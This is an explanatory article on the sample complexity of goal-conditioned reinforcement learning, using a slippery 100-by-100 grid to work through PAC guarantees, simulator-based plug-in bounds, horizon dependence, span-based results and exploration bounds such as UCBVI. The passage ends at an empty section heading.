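# Sample complexity of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: how the cost grows with states, actions, goals and horizon

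## What is being counted, and under what rules?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to reach many different goals and receives the current goal as an instruction, such as a shelf number for a warehouse robot. The agent's sample complexity is the amount of experience it needs before its behaviour comes close to the best possible. Theorists write this amount as a formula in the number of states (S), actions (A) and goals (G), and the horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. The formula depends a good deal on what counts as a sample and how the agent may collect one.

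### States, actions and goals

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, which are together called the dynamics. Chen and colleagues assume that it does know the reward function. This suits goals well because an agent sent to a particular place can usually tell whether it is there.

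A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value V^π(s) is the total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π, with later rewards shrunk by the discount:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. V⋆ and Q⋆ denote the best achievable values. At least one policy attains V⋆ from every state at once, and an agent with the table Q⋆ can follow such a policy by taking the action with the highest entry in the current state's row.

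A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and a commanded goal g as input. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), the next state depends only on the current state and action, and g affects only the reward. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie and colleagues, 2026) adds a stopping rule that also depends on the goal, since the attempt ends when the agent reaches it. The agent needs no data to learn the reward or the stopping rule, because it knows both once it knows the goal. Only the dynamics are unknown, and they are the same for all goals.

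*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) writes the same problem as a larger MDP, in which each state is a pair of an original state and a goal, and the goal never changes. This is correct, but it obscures the fact that the dynamics are the same for every goal. The larger MDP has S×G states, and a learner given only that number would learn the same dynamics G times.

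### The grid

For example, a 100-by-100 grid with four moves in each cell has S = 10,000 states, A = 4 actions and 40,000 state-action pairs. A move usually takes the agent one cell in the chosen direction, but sometimes it fails or takes the agent to a different neighbouring cell. The probabilities vary from cell to cell, and the agent doesn't know them. If each move always had the same result, trying every pair once would reveal the dynamics completely, so 40,000 samples would be enough. Any cell can be the goal, so G can be as large as 10,000. The agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, and a policy is good enough if it takes at most 5 more steps than the best one.

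With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is 100 steps. A reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps, and an agent that never reaches the goal collects a total discounted reward of −100. Discounting also means that the same tolerance allows more wasted steps farther from the goal. A route of d steps has value −100(1 − 0.99^d), which is −9.6 for ten steps and −63.4 for a hundred. A loss of 5 therefore corresponds to about five wasted steps close to the goal, but to a detour of about fourteen steps from a hundred steps away.

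The other common way to bound the future is a fixed horizon, where each episode lasts H steps (here 100) and rewards count in full. *DISCOVER* (2025), a paper on practice goals for agents with sparse rewards, uses a fixed horizon with a reward of −1 per step and ends the episode early if the agent reaches its goal. Chen and colleagues let the dynamics of a fixed-horizon problem differ from step to step, which theorists call time-inhomogeneous. A learner that must allow for this has to handle 4 million combinations of state, action and step instead of 40,000 state-action pairs. The grid is time-homogeneous, since a slippery cell is equally slippery at step 3 and step 90. Even there, the best move can depend on how many steps remain, because an agent forty steps from its goal with thirty steps left has no reason to avoid a risky shortcut.

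### Two ways to reward arrival

Many papers instead give a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step, as in *A tale of two goals* (2025). *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) calls this the goal-reward representation and the penalty per step the action-penalty representation.

In the discounted grid, step penalties and an arrival reward rank all policies the same way. If the agent arrives on step T, the penalties add up to −100 + 100γ^T and the arrival reward is worth γ^(T−1), so a policy's value under penalties is always −100 plus 99 times its value under the arrival reward. The scale does change, so a tolerance of 5 steps under penalties becomes about 0.05 under the arrival reward. Keeping the tolerance at 5 would make every policy acceptable, including one that never moves.

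Without discounting, the two rewards can make different routes optimal. Suppose one route takes 60 steps and is safe, while another takes 20 steps but has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a pit. Over 100 steps, the penalties average −60 for the safe route and −28 for the risky one, so the risky route is better. Under the undiscounted arrival reward, the safe route is better because it earns 1, while the risky one averages 0.9. Koenig and Liu study this kind of case, with robots near steep slopes and staircases, where reaching the goal matters more than reaching it quickly.

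The choice of reward also affects learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that when the only reward comes on arrival, all unsuccessful attempts have the same total, so the agent has no guidance until it first reaches a goal. A penalty per step also gives failed attempts of equal length the same total, but it changes the agent's estimates along the way. If all estimates start at zero, the estimate for each move the agent tries drops below those for untried moves, which encourages it to explore. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalizing each action, or changing the starting estimates, is enough to make exploration tractable for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates a table of Q-values after every step.

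### The guarantee

Samples are random, so no learner can promise success outright. The usual promise is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It has an accuracy ε and a permitted chance of failure δ, and for a goal-conditioned policy it reads:

with probability at least 1−δ, V⋆_g(s) − V^π_g(s) ≤ ε for every goal g and every state s.

A policy that meets the inequality is ε-optimal. In the grid ε is 5, and δ might be 0.05.

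Because "for every goal" comes after "with probability", the guarantee must hold for all goals at once. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026), which studies serving many mixtures of rewards from one dataset, distinguishes a guarantee that holds for all mixtures at once from a weaker one that holds for each mixture separately. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 goals, the weaker guarantee would allow the learner to fail on 500 goals on average, and a user who picked a goal after training might pick one of those.

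The number ε means little until one knows the range of the values. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that shaped much of the vocabulary, multiplies all discounted values by 1−γ so that they lie between 0 and 1. The grid's tolerance is then 0.05, a twentieth of the range. Kakade's reason is that a fixed ε on the raw scale becomes a harsher and harsher demand as the horizon grows, which puts extra factors of 1/(1−γ) into the bounds. A formula that contains 1/ε² on the raw scale loses two powers of the horizon when ε becomes a fraction of the range. Two papers can therefore print different exponents for the same cost. (Most theorems also want rewards between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to every reward in the grid, and letting the agent rest at the goal after arrival, raises all values by 100 and leaves the gaps between policies as they were.)

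An upper bound on sample complexity is proved by giving an algorithm and showing that a certain number of samples is enough for it to succeed on every MDP of a given size. A lower bound is proved by constructing a family of hard MDPs and showing that no algorithm can succeed on all of them with fewer than a certain number of samples. When the two bounds match, they give the minimax sample complexity, which is the number of samples the best algorithm needs on the hardest MDP of that size. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) warn in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that their worst-case bounds can be too conservative for problems met in practice. A mildly slippery grid with 10,000 states, for example, is probably much easier than the hardest MDP of that size.

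The notation also hides constant factors. O(·) marks an upper bound up to a constant factor, Ω(·) a lower bound, and Θ(·) both. A tilde, as in Õ(·), means that logarithmic factors are hidden too. These need not be small. The natural logarithm of 40,000/0.05, for example, is about 13.6. Bounds that involve goals need particular care, because the tilde can hide a dependence on log G. Wang writes out the logarithm of the number of rewards and hides the others, while *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021) states one of its bounds with a factor of log(G) inside the Õ. Such formulas are good for predicting how the sample complexity changes when the grid doubles in size, but poor for predicting its actual value.

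### Where the data come from

A generative model is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a next state drawn from the true probabilities. In the grid, a learner could sample each of the 40,000 state-action pairs 100 times, for 4 million queries in all, without having to navigate to each state. In the university lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson calls this the most favourable way to collect data and uses it as a baseline. It removes the need to explore, leaving only the question of how much information a good policy requires.

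An online agent begins each episode in a start state and sees only the results of its own moves, so it must reach a distant cell before it can try a move there. With episodes of 100 steps from one corner of the square, nearly half the cells are out of reach. Guarantees for this setting therefore usually concern the value from the start state, not from every state. Kakade also considers a stricter version in which the agent learns from one continuous run without any resets, and regards it as the most challenging case.

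An offline learner works from a fixed dataset, and the number of records in it can be a poor guide to how well the learner will do. Jamieson shows that the error in evaluating a policy depends on how often the policy visits each state and action compared with how often they appear in the data. If every record comes from the west half of the grid, ten million more from there will not teach an agent to cross the east half. Bounds for this setting therefore include some measure of coverage, as the one in Wibault and colleagues does.

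The units differ too. Generative-model bounds count queries, while online bounds often count episodes. A 100-step episode contains up to 100 transitions, but converting episodes to transitions doesn't make the comparison fair, because the online agent could not choose which states those transitions started from. Wang similarly notes that the horizon's exponent in a bound on episodes is not directly comparable to its exponent in a bound on queries.

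### Two quantities with one name

The guarantee above applies to one meaning of "sample complexity", the number of samples a learner takes before it returns an ε-optimal policy. How badly the learner performs while collecting those samples does not count. This hardly matters for a learner with a simulator.

Kakade's "sample complexity of exploration" measures something else. The agent acts forever and never hands anything over, and the count is the number of time steps t at which its expected return from then on falls more than ε short of the best possible:

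V^{A_t}(s_t) < V⋆(s_t) − ε

where A_t is whatever the agent would go on to do from step t, further learning included. Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ, this count stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ). Oh and Iyengar (2018), in *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, spell out that the bound must hold wherever the agent starts. The definition puts no limit on when the bad steps happen, or on how bad they are. Strehl and colleagues contrast this with the older PAC idea from supervised learning, where the learner makes all its mistakes first and then commits itself.

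An agent can do well on Kakade's count and still be useless for most goals. If it starts near its goal and soon learns the few cells in between, it may act well from then on without ever seeing the far side of the grid. Kakade states that the guarantee covers only the states the agent happens to visit and does not promise a good policy from every state. In addition, the goal never changes in the larger MDP of state-goal pairs, so one unbroken run of experience would test only a single goal. Counting the samples needed before the algorithm returns a policy therefore better suits an agent that must reach any goal it is given.

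People do confuse the two measures. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the sample complexity of finding an ε-optimal goal-reaching policy from Lattimore and Hutter's *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012), but their bound is on Kakade's measure, the number of time steps on which the learner's policy is not ε-optimal. Such a bound doesn't tell the learner when it can stop, since some of those steps may lie far in the future. Work on online learning also uses regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy, and Chen and colleagues note that under suitable conditions a regret bound can be converted into a PAC bound.

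### Samples, computation and memory

None of these counts includes the computation needed to turn data into a policy. In *The Sample Complexity (with a Generative Model)*, lecture slides from a Harvard course, Kakade and Brantley distinguish how hard it is to compute the best policy when the MDP is fully known from how many transitions one must observe when it is not. Strehl and colleagues list memory as another separate measure. Wang counts only simulator queries, not the resources needed to store or evaluate the policies. Ghugare and colleagues prove that in some environments a policy with too little computation per decision falls arbitrarily far short of the best policy, a shortfall that more data would not fix.

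With many goals, a learner can need far more memory than samples. A table of goal-conditioned Q-values has S×G×A entries, which comes to 400 million for the grid with every cell as a possible goal. Yet a learner could fill the whole table from the 4 million queries above by estimating the dynamics once and using the same estimates to compute the best moves for each of the 10,000 goals. The entries may not be accurate, because 100 tries per pair may not be enough. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* reports a similar difference between computation and samples for one of its algorithms, whose computation grows in proportion to G while its sample bound grows only with the logarithm of G.

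A Q-table that covers every goal also removes the usual memory advantage of model-free methods. Chen and colleagues distinguish model-based methods, which estimate the dynamics and then plan, from model-free methods such as Q-learning, which estimate values directly and save memory by not storing the dynamics. For one goal in the grid, Q-learning stores 40,000 Q-values, whereas a full table of the dynamics has S×S×A = 400 million transition probabilities. When every state is a goal, the Q-table also has 400 million entries. The dynamics can then be stored in less memory than the Q-table, because a move in the grid can end in at most five cells, so about 200,000 probabilities describe them completely.

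The error bound in Wibault and colleagues contains the product S×G×A, which is the size of the Q-table. The table's size determines how much the agent must store, but does not by itself give a sample bound. Whether the agent must also gather G times as much experience depends on how much the data collected for one goal can help it learn another.

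## How many samples does one goal take when any action can be tried anywhere?

For a single goal, and with a simulator that accepts any state and action, theorists have answered this question almost completely. A learner that must return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ needs about

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

queries, times a constant and the logarithm of SA/δ. The cost grows in proportion to the numbers of states and actions, with the square of 1/ε and with the cube of the effective horizon. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved upper and lower bounds of this form that differ only in the constant, for learners that fix the number of queries per pair in advance. In the grid, the formula comes to 40,000 × 1,000,000 / 25 = 1.6 billion queries, which means trying every move in every cell 40,000 times.

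### Estimate the dynamics, then plan

The most obvious algorithm already achieves this. It queries every state-action pair n times and estimates each transition probability by a frequency:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of times s′ followed s and a) / n

These estimates and the known reward define an empirical MDP. The learner computes the best policy for this MDP and returns it. Theorists call this the plug-in approach. The goal affects only the planning step, since no query depends on the reward.

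Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, showed that any planning algorithm works if it is accurate enough. In their theorem, a planning error in the empirical MDP can add a loss up to 9/(1−γ) times as large in the true MDP. For the grid that factor is 900, so the planner has to come within about 0.001 of the best value in the empirical MDP to keep the extra loss below one step. Reaching that accuracy takes computing time but no further queries.

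### Why the number of states enters only once

Jamieson starts with an argument in which the learner accurately estimates all S²A transition probabilities in the full table, 400 million for the grid. To keep the total error in the estimated distribution small for every state-action pair, n has to grow in proportion to S, and the number of queries becomes S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²). The empirical MDP then predicts the value of every possible policy to within ε, which is much more than the learner needs, because it returns only one policy.

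The extra factor of S disappears once the analysis concentrates on the best policy. When an agent weighs up an action, the transition probabilities matter only through the average value of the next state:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′), summed over all next states s′

V⋆ is fixed by the true MDP and doesn't depend on the samples, so for each state-action pair the learner estimates a single average of V⋆ over next states. The number of samples this takes doesn't grow with the number of possible next states, just as a pollster estimating mean income needs about as many interviews in a city of ten million as in a city of one million. There are SA averages to estimate, so S appears in the formula only once, and getting them all right together adds only the logarithm.

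A learner can thus plan well with a model that is mostly wrong in its details, as Agarwal and colleagues stress. In an MDP with a million states, 40,000 tries of an action are too few to estimate a million separate probabilities well, but they can be enough to estimate the average next value. This doesn't apply to the 100-by-100 grid at a tolerance of 5 steps, where the 1.6 billion queries outnumber the 400 million probabilities. The formula gives fewer queries than probabilities there only when the tolerance exceeds 10 steps.

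The argument has a weakness, however. V⋆ is fixed, but the learner uses the samples to choose its policy, so that policy's value in the empirical MDP is a biased estimate of its true value. The learner can choose a bad policy because it happens to look good on those samples. Much of the later work on this problem went into showing that this bias adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed.

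### From the fourth power of the horizon to the third

With the grid's rewards shifted to lie between 0 and 1, its values lie between 0 and 100. If the learner has tried each state-action pair n times, its estimate of the average next value is slightly off for each pair. These one-step errors add up along a route, but the discount limits the accumulation to about 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 in the grid.

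The size of a one-step error depends on which inequality one uses to bound it. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the quantity being averaged. If the range is R, the average of n samples is off by about R/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. With R = 100 and 100 steps, the total error in the Q-values is at most about 10,000/√n. Setting this equal to 5 gives n = 4 million tries per pair. In general the result is

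n ≈ 1 / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

and the whole grid would take 160 billion queries.

This bound covers only the Q-values, and a policy based on them can do worse than their accuracy suggests. At each step the agent may pick an action whose estimate is a little too high, and it can repeat such mistakes for the whole effective horizon. The standard conversion multiplies the error by 2/(1−γ), so, as Jamieson shows, the number of queries needed for a good policy grows as the sixth power of the effective horizon. For the grid, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ queries. The crude argument with S² gives the same figure, because the grid's 10,000 states happen to equal the square of its effective horizon, so dropping a factor of S has not yet reduced the number of queries for the grid.

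*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) reduced the fourth power for Q-values to the third by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, whose main term depends on the standard deviation instead of the range. This helps because the outcome of one move usually changes an agent's prospects by much less than 100. Making the improvement hold for every MDP also required proving that the standard deviation can't be large at every step of a route.

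They did so with an equation for the variance of the return. Let W(s, a) be the variance of the total discounted reward when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy. Then

W(s, a) = γ² Var[V(s′)] + γ² E[W(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The equation has the same form as the one for values, with the variance of the next value in place of the reward. If one expands it step by step, the variance of the whole return is the discounted sum of the variances that the individual moves introduce. The return always lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so its variance is at most 1/(1−γ)². That is a limit on all the moves together.

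In the grid, the variances along a route therefore add up to no more than 10,000. Spread evenly over 100 steps, that is 100 per step, or a standard deviation of 10. A single move could have a much larger standard deviation, for example if it determined whether the agent ever reached the goal, but a route can't contain many moves like that. The total error is now about 100 × 10/√n = 1,000/√n, and 40,000 tries per pair bring it down to 5. For a general MDP, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the limit on the sum of the variances into a limit of order 1/(1−γ)^1.5 on the sum of the standard deviations. The number of samples needed grows with the square of that sum, which gives the cube, 1/(1−γ)^3.

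### Why no method can do with much less

Azar and colleagues also built a family of MDPs on which every learner needs about this many samples to estimate the Q-values. Each state-action pair in the first layer leads to its own state, where the agent earns a reward of 1 per step and stays with probability p at each step. Otherwise, the agent moves to a state that it can never leave and where it earns nothing. The pair's Q-value is γ/(1−γp), so the learner has to estimate p.

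With γ = 0.99, the proof sets p to about 0.99663. The agent then has a 0.337% chance of leaving at each step and stays for 297 steps on average, and the Q-value is 74.3. Now suppose the chance of leaving is 0.300% instead. The average stay rises to 333 steps and the Q-value to 76.3. A learner that must be accurate to within 1 has to give different answers in the two cases, but it can tell them apart only by observing a rare event whose frequency differs by a tenth. That takes on the order of 25,000 tries. In general, the two probabilities differ by an amount of order (1−γ)²ε, while the variance of a single try is of order 1−γ. The number of tries needed is the variance divided by the square of the difference:

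(1−γ) / ((1−γ)²ε)² = 1 / ((1−γ)³ε²)

Each state-action pair has its own loop, and samples from one loop carry no information about any other. The learner therefore has to repeat the sampling for every pair, which gives the factor SA.

A lower bound for estimating Q-values doesn't necessarily apply to finding a good policy, since an agent may find the right action without estimating its value accurately. Zurek and Chen therefore proved a separate lower bound for policies. They also report gaps in the proof of the lower bound that Azar and colleagues published in a 2013 version of their work. The new bound includes the factor log(SA/δ), but it covers only learners that decide in advance how often to query each state-action pair. For learners that choose each query based on earlier results, the best lower bound in Zurek and Chen's survey, from Feng and colleagues in 2020, has the same cubic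 dependence on the horizon but only a log(1/δ) factor. In the grid, the two logarithms are 13.6 and 3.0. Adaptive querying might therefore reduce the worst-case number of samples by a modest factor, but not by a power of the horizon.

The constants leave much more uncertainty about the number of queries needed. For a tolerance of one step and δ = 0.05, Zurek and Chen's upper bound has a constant of 37² and guarantees success after about 9 × 10¹⁴ queries. Their lower bound shows that the hardest MDPs of the grid's size need at least about 6.6 million. The formula without constants gives 40 billion. At the grid's usual tolerance of 5, the upper bound with its constant gives 3.6 × 10¹³ queries, while the 1.6 billion at the start of this section leaves the constant out.

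### How the bound for policies caught up

Getting from the first bounds to this result took more than twenty years, and most of the difficulty was in returning a good policy at an ordinary tolerance. Kearns and Singh introduced the generative model in 1999 with an algorithm called phased Q-learning. They did not state how its sample complexity depends on the horizon, but Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, put the dependence at the seventh power. The cubic bound of 2012 was for Q-values. Getting an ε-optimal policy from it in the standard way requires Q-values accurate to (1−γ)ε, which raises the exponent from three to five. Azar and colleagues avoided this increase in 2013, but only for very small ε. In the grid, their theorem applies to tolerances of up to a tenth of a step.

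Sidford and colleagues were the first to prove the cubic bound for policies at tolerances that don't shrink as the number of states grows. They did not use the plug-in approach. Their algorithm repeatedly updates a table of values, and it keeps every entry below what the current policy really earns. When the table comes within ε of the best values, the policy must be at least as good as the table, so nothing is lost in the conversion. The algorithm also saves samples by estimating the average next value carefully for one reference table. In later rounds it estimates only the change from that reference, which has a much smaller range and so needs fewer samples. (Drawing a full set of fresh samples in every round would cost another factor of the horizon.)

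Agarwal and colleagues then showed, through a better analysis, that the plug-in approach was already good enough. To handle the flattering samples described above, they imagine, for one state at a time, an empirical MDP in which the agent, on reaching that state, stays there forever and collects a fixed value u. This altered MDP doesn't use the samples from that state, so the ordinary inequalities apply to them. With the correct u, it has the same best values as the original empirical MDP. The correct u depends on the samples, so the proof covers a list of candidates. Theirs is the first of these cubic bounds for policies to cover the grid's tolerance of 5 steps.

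Their theorem still required at least SA/(1−γ)² queries, or 400 million in the grid, however loose the tolerance. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lowered this minimum to SA/(1−γ), up to a logarithmic factor. One of its two algorithms adds a tiny random amount to each reward before planning, so that one policy is best in the empirical MDP by a clear margin. This needs no new samples. The other algorithm leaves the rewards unchanged and, in each state, picks the first action on a fixed list that comes close enough to the best.

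Li and colleagues also explain that the minimum can't go lower because, with fewer than about 1/(1−γ) tries per pair, no learner can be sure of doing better than a random guess on the hardest MDPs. For the grid's horizon, that threshold is 100 tries per pair, or 4 million queries. The dataset that filled the table of goal-conditioned Q-values in the previous section was exactly this size, so the worst-case theory gives no guarantee for it.

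*The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) removed the need for random changes to the rewards. The remaining problem was the logarithm, which in earlier proofs also contained the horizon or the tolerance because the list of candidates for u had to grow with them. Zurek and Chen proved that the relevant error always increases with u, so checking one value on either side of the correct one is enough. In the grid, removing the horizon from the logarithm lowers the logarithm from about 18.2 to 13.6.

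| Result for policies | Power of 1/(1−γ) | Largest tolerance covered | In the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Singh, 1999 (restricted class of MDPs) | 7 | 1/(1−γ) | 100 |
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 version | 3 | 1/√((1−γ)S) | 0.1 |
| Sidford and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 3 | 1/√(1−γ) | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 | 1/(1−γ) | 100 |
| Zurek and Chen, sharp logarithm | 3 | 1/(1−γ) | 100 |

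### When the agent can always get back

The MDPs in the lower bound of Azar and colleagues are hard partly because they contain traps. A single move can drop the agent out of its loop, after which it never earns reward again. In the grid, a slip usually delays the agent by a step or two, because it can walk back.

Zurek and Chen (2023), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*, turned this difference into a better bound. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it is bound to leave for good whatever it does. Such an MDP is called weakly communicating. Its difficulty depends on the span, which is the largest advantage in total reward that one starting state can have over another when the agent acts optimally for an unlimited time. For a goal where the agent can wait, the span is the expected travel time from the worst starting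 cell. If the span is no larger than the effective horizon, the number of queries falls to about

SA · span / ((1−γ)²ε²)

so the span takes the place of one of the three factors of 1/(1−γ).

The saving comes from a tighter bound on the variance of the return. Suppose the grid's discount factor is 0.999, for an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, and the span is 250. The horizon can be divided into four stretches of 250 steps. Within a stretch, total reward can differ by at most 250 between runs. The cell where the agent ends up adds a difference of roughly 250 at most, because the span limits how much better one cell can be than another. Each stretch therefore adds a variance of order 250², and the four together add about 250,000. The earlier argument used a bound of 1,000,000, so the number of queries falls to a quarter, from 1.6 × 10¹² to 4 × 10¹¹. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and the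 same span, it would fall by a factor of 40.

At the usual discount factor of 0.99, the theorem does not lower the number of samples needed for the grid. A trip between opposite corners takes at least 198 moves, so a goal in a corner has a span well above the effective horizon of 100, and the theorem does not apply. Even a goal in the middle is about 100 moves from the farthest corner, not counting slips. The cubic bound is already based on the assumption that nothing beyond 100 steps matters much, so knowing that the agent could recover within 200 steps adds little.

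Many goals call for a quantity that does not depend on the reward. One such quantity is the diameter D, the longest expected time the fastest policy takes to get from any state to any other. The span for any one goal is never larger than D, so D bounds the span whichever cell becomes the goal. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* gives a bound of SA·D/((1−γ)²ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, for every meaningful tolerance ε. The learner can run the algorithm without knowing D, but it would need some estimate of D to tell from this bound when it had enough samples.

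The same reasoning extends to undiscounted agents judged by their average reward per step. Zurek and Chen's 2026 paper gives a sample complexity of SA·span/ε² times log(SA/δ), where ε is now the loss per step, and proves a lower bound that matches up to constants when the queries are fixed in advance. The span, which reflects the time the agent needs to recover from a bad position, replaces the horizon in this formula.

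Whether these results apply depends on how one models the goal. If an attempt ends on arrival, the goal is a state that the agent cannot leave, so the MDP is no longer weakly communicating. Letting the agent wait at the goal or walk away restores the condition without changing the best route. A single avoidable pit that the agent can never leave also breaks the condition, and remodeling cannot fix this because the agent really is trapped. The span-based theorem then no longer applies, and only the cubic bound still holds.

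## How does the cost change when the agent must explore, and where does the horizon enter?

For a single goal, losing the simulator costs less than one might expect. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the worst-case cost of coming within ε of the best expected return from the start state is about

SAH²/ε² episodes,

apart from constants and logarithms. In the grid, with 100 steps per episode and a tolerance of 5 steps, this comes to 16 million episodes, or 1.6 billion transitions, the same number as with the simulator. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it covers only the start state. Theorists have also proved that an algorithm attains this formula on every MDP only for very small ε, and a tolerance of 5 steps in the grid is far outside that range.

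### Acting as if uncertain moves were good

Random moves are a poor way to explore. In an open grid, 100 of them take the agent only about 10 cells from its start. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent that explores by mixing in random actions can take exponentially long to learn. Their algorithm, UCBVI, uses optimism instead, giving each action the highest value that the data plausibly allow and taking the action with the highest of these values.

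Suppose the grid's rewards are shifted as before, so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 100. Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, just as a plug-in learner does. It then works backward from the last step of the episode and gives each action in each state a score:

Q_h(s, a) = min{ H, r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) + b(s, a) }

Here V_{h+1}(s′) is the highest score in state s′ at the next step, and b(s, a) is a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries action a in state s more often. An untried action gets the maximum score of 100, as if the agent were already at the goal. During the episode, the agent always takes the action with the highest score. It then adds the new transitions to its counts and recomputes the scores.

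In the simplest version, the bonus is proportional to H/√N, where N is the number of tries so far. This is the form of the error bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for an average of N values between 0 and H. With probability at least 1−δ, the bonuses always keep every score at or above the true best value.

Now suppose that the agent's next episode will, on average, be more than 5 steps worse than the best policy's. The score at the start state is at least the best achievable value, so it exceeds the value of the agent's policy by more than 5. Only the bonuses and the estimation errors they cover can explain the difference. The agent's route must therefore include moves that it hasn't tried often enough, and the episode supplies data that reduces the uncertainty about them. The agent also saves effort by ignoring any region that would be useless even on the most favourable reading of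 the data.

With the constants used in the proof, the agent would explore for a very long time. The bonus in the simple version is 7HL/√N, where L is a logarithmic term equal to about 36 for a run of 1.6 billion steps in the grid. With this bonus, the agent would give a move the maximum score until it had tried it about 65,000 times, but 1.6 billion steps spread evenly allow only 40,000 tries per move.

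### From bonuses to a number of episodes

Without those constants, the bonuses give the right formula. After 16 million episodes, an agent that has spread its steps evenly has tried each state-action pair 40,000 times. A bonus of 100/√N is then half a step per move, so the agent might still be losing 50 steps over an episode. Reducing that possible loss to 5 steps takes 100 times as many episodes. In general, this simple bonus gives a total of SAH³/ε² episodes.

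The better version of UCBVI bases the bonus on the estimated variance of the next state's value, so the total-variance argument from the previous section applies. A typical standard deviation along a route is at most about 10 instead of 100. The bonus falls to 0.05 per move, or 5 steps per episode, and the number of episodes needed falls to SAH²/ε².

If the dynamics may differ from step to step, the agent can no longer pool data from step 3 with data from step 90. Each of the 100 steps now needs its own estimate, so the same 40,000 tries leave only 400 for each. Each bonus is ten times as large, and the agent needs 100 times as many episodes to compensate. Time-inhomogeneous dynamics therefore multiply the number of episodes needed by H.

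These calculations bound the regret, but the agent still has to choose a policy. If it picks one of its past policies at random, its average loss is the regret divided by the number of episodes. A small average loss does not guarantee a small loss with probability 0.95. To get that guarantee, the agent can draw a handful of past policies, test each for several thousand more episodes and keep the best.

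### Why the worst case needs so many episodes

Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first lower bound for this setting, using an MDP in which almost every step is uninformative. From the start state, the agent moves at random to one of nearly S decision states. Its action there leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 on every remaining step, or to a bad state, which gives none, and the agent stays in that state until the episode ends. In each decision state, one unknown action has a slightly better chance of reaching the good state.

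With 100 steps per episode, an advantage of 0.05 in that chance is worth 5 units of reward. Telling a 55% chance from a 50% chance takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 tries. Each episode tests only one of the 40,000 state-action pairs, so the agent needs about 16 million episodes. In general, a reward difference of ε over H steps corresponds to an advantage of ε/H, so each pair takes on the order of H²/ε² tries. Counting steps instead of episodes adds a third factor of H, because the agent spends nearly all of each episode waiting for it to end.

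*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a harder example for inhomogeneous dynamics, in which timing also matters. The agent starts in a waiting state, chooses when to leave, and then moves down a branching tree to one of many leaves, where its final action leads to a good or a bad state. Only one combination of leaf, action and time raises the chance of reaching the good state. There are on the order of S×A×H combinations, and the agent can again test only one per episode, so the bound becomes SAH³/ε².

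Their proof also covers a more useful range of tolerances. Dann and Brunskill's theorem applies only when ε is below about H/35,000, or 0.003 steps in the grid, whereas theirs applies up to H/24, or about 4 steps. But its constant of 1/3,456 makes the guaranteed number of episodes much lower than the formula suggests. For a problem about the size of the grid, with a tolerance of 4 steps and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives 2.2 million episodes, while the formula without constants gives 2.5 billion.

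One of the three powers of H comes from having H separate sets of transition probabilities to learn. A recent survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also gives H³ as the correct scaling, but attributes this power to a union bound over the steps of the episode. A union bound can't account for it, because over H events it adds only a logarithm of H.

### Removing the extra factor of S

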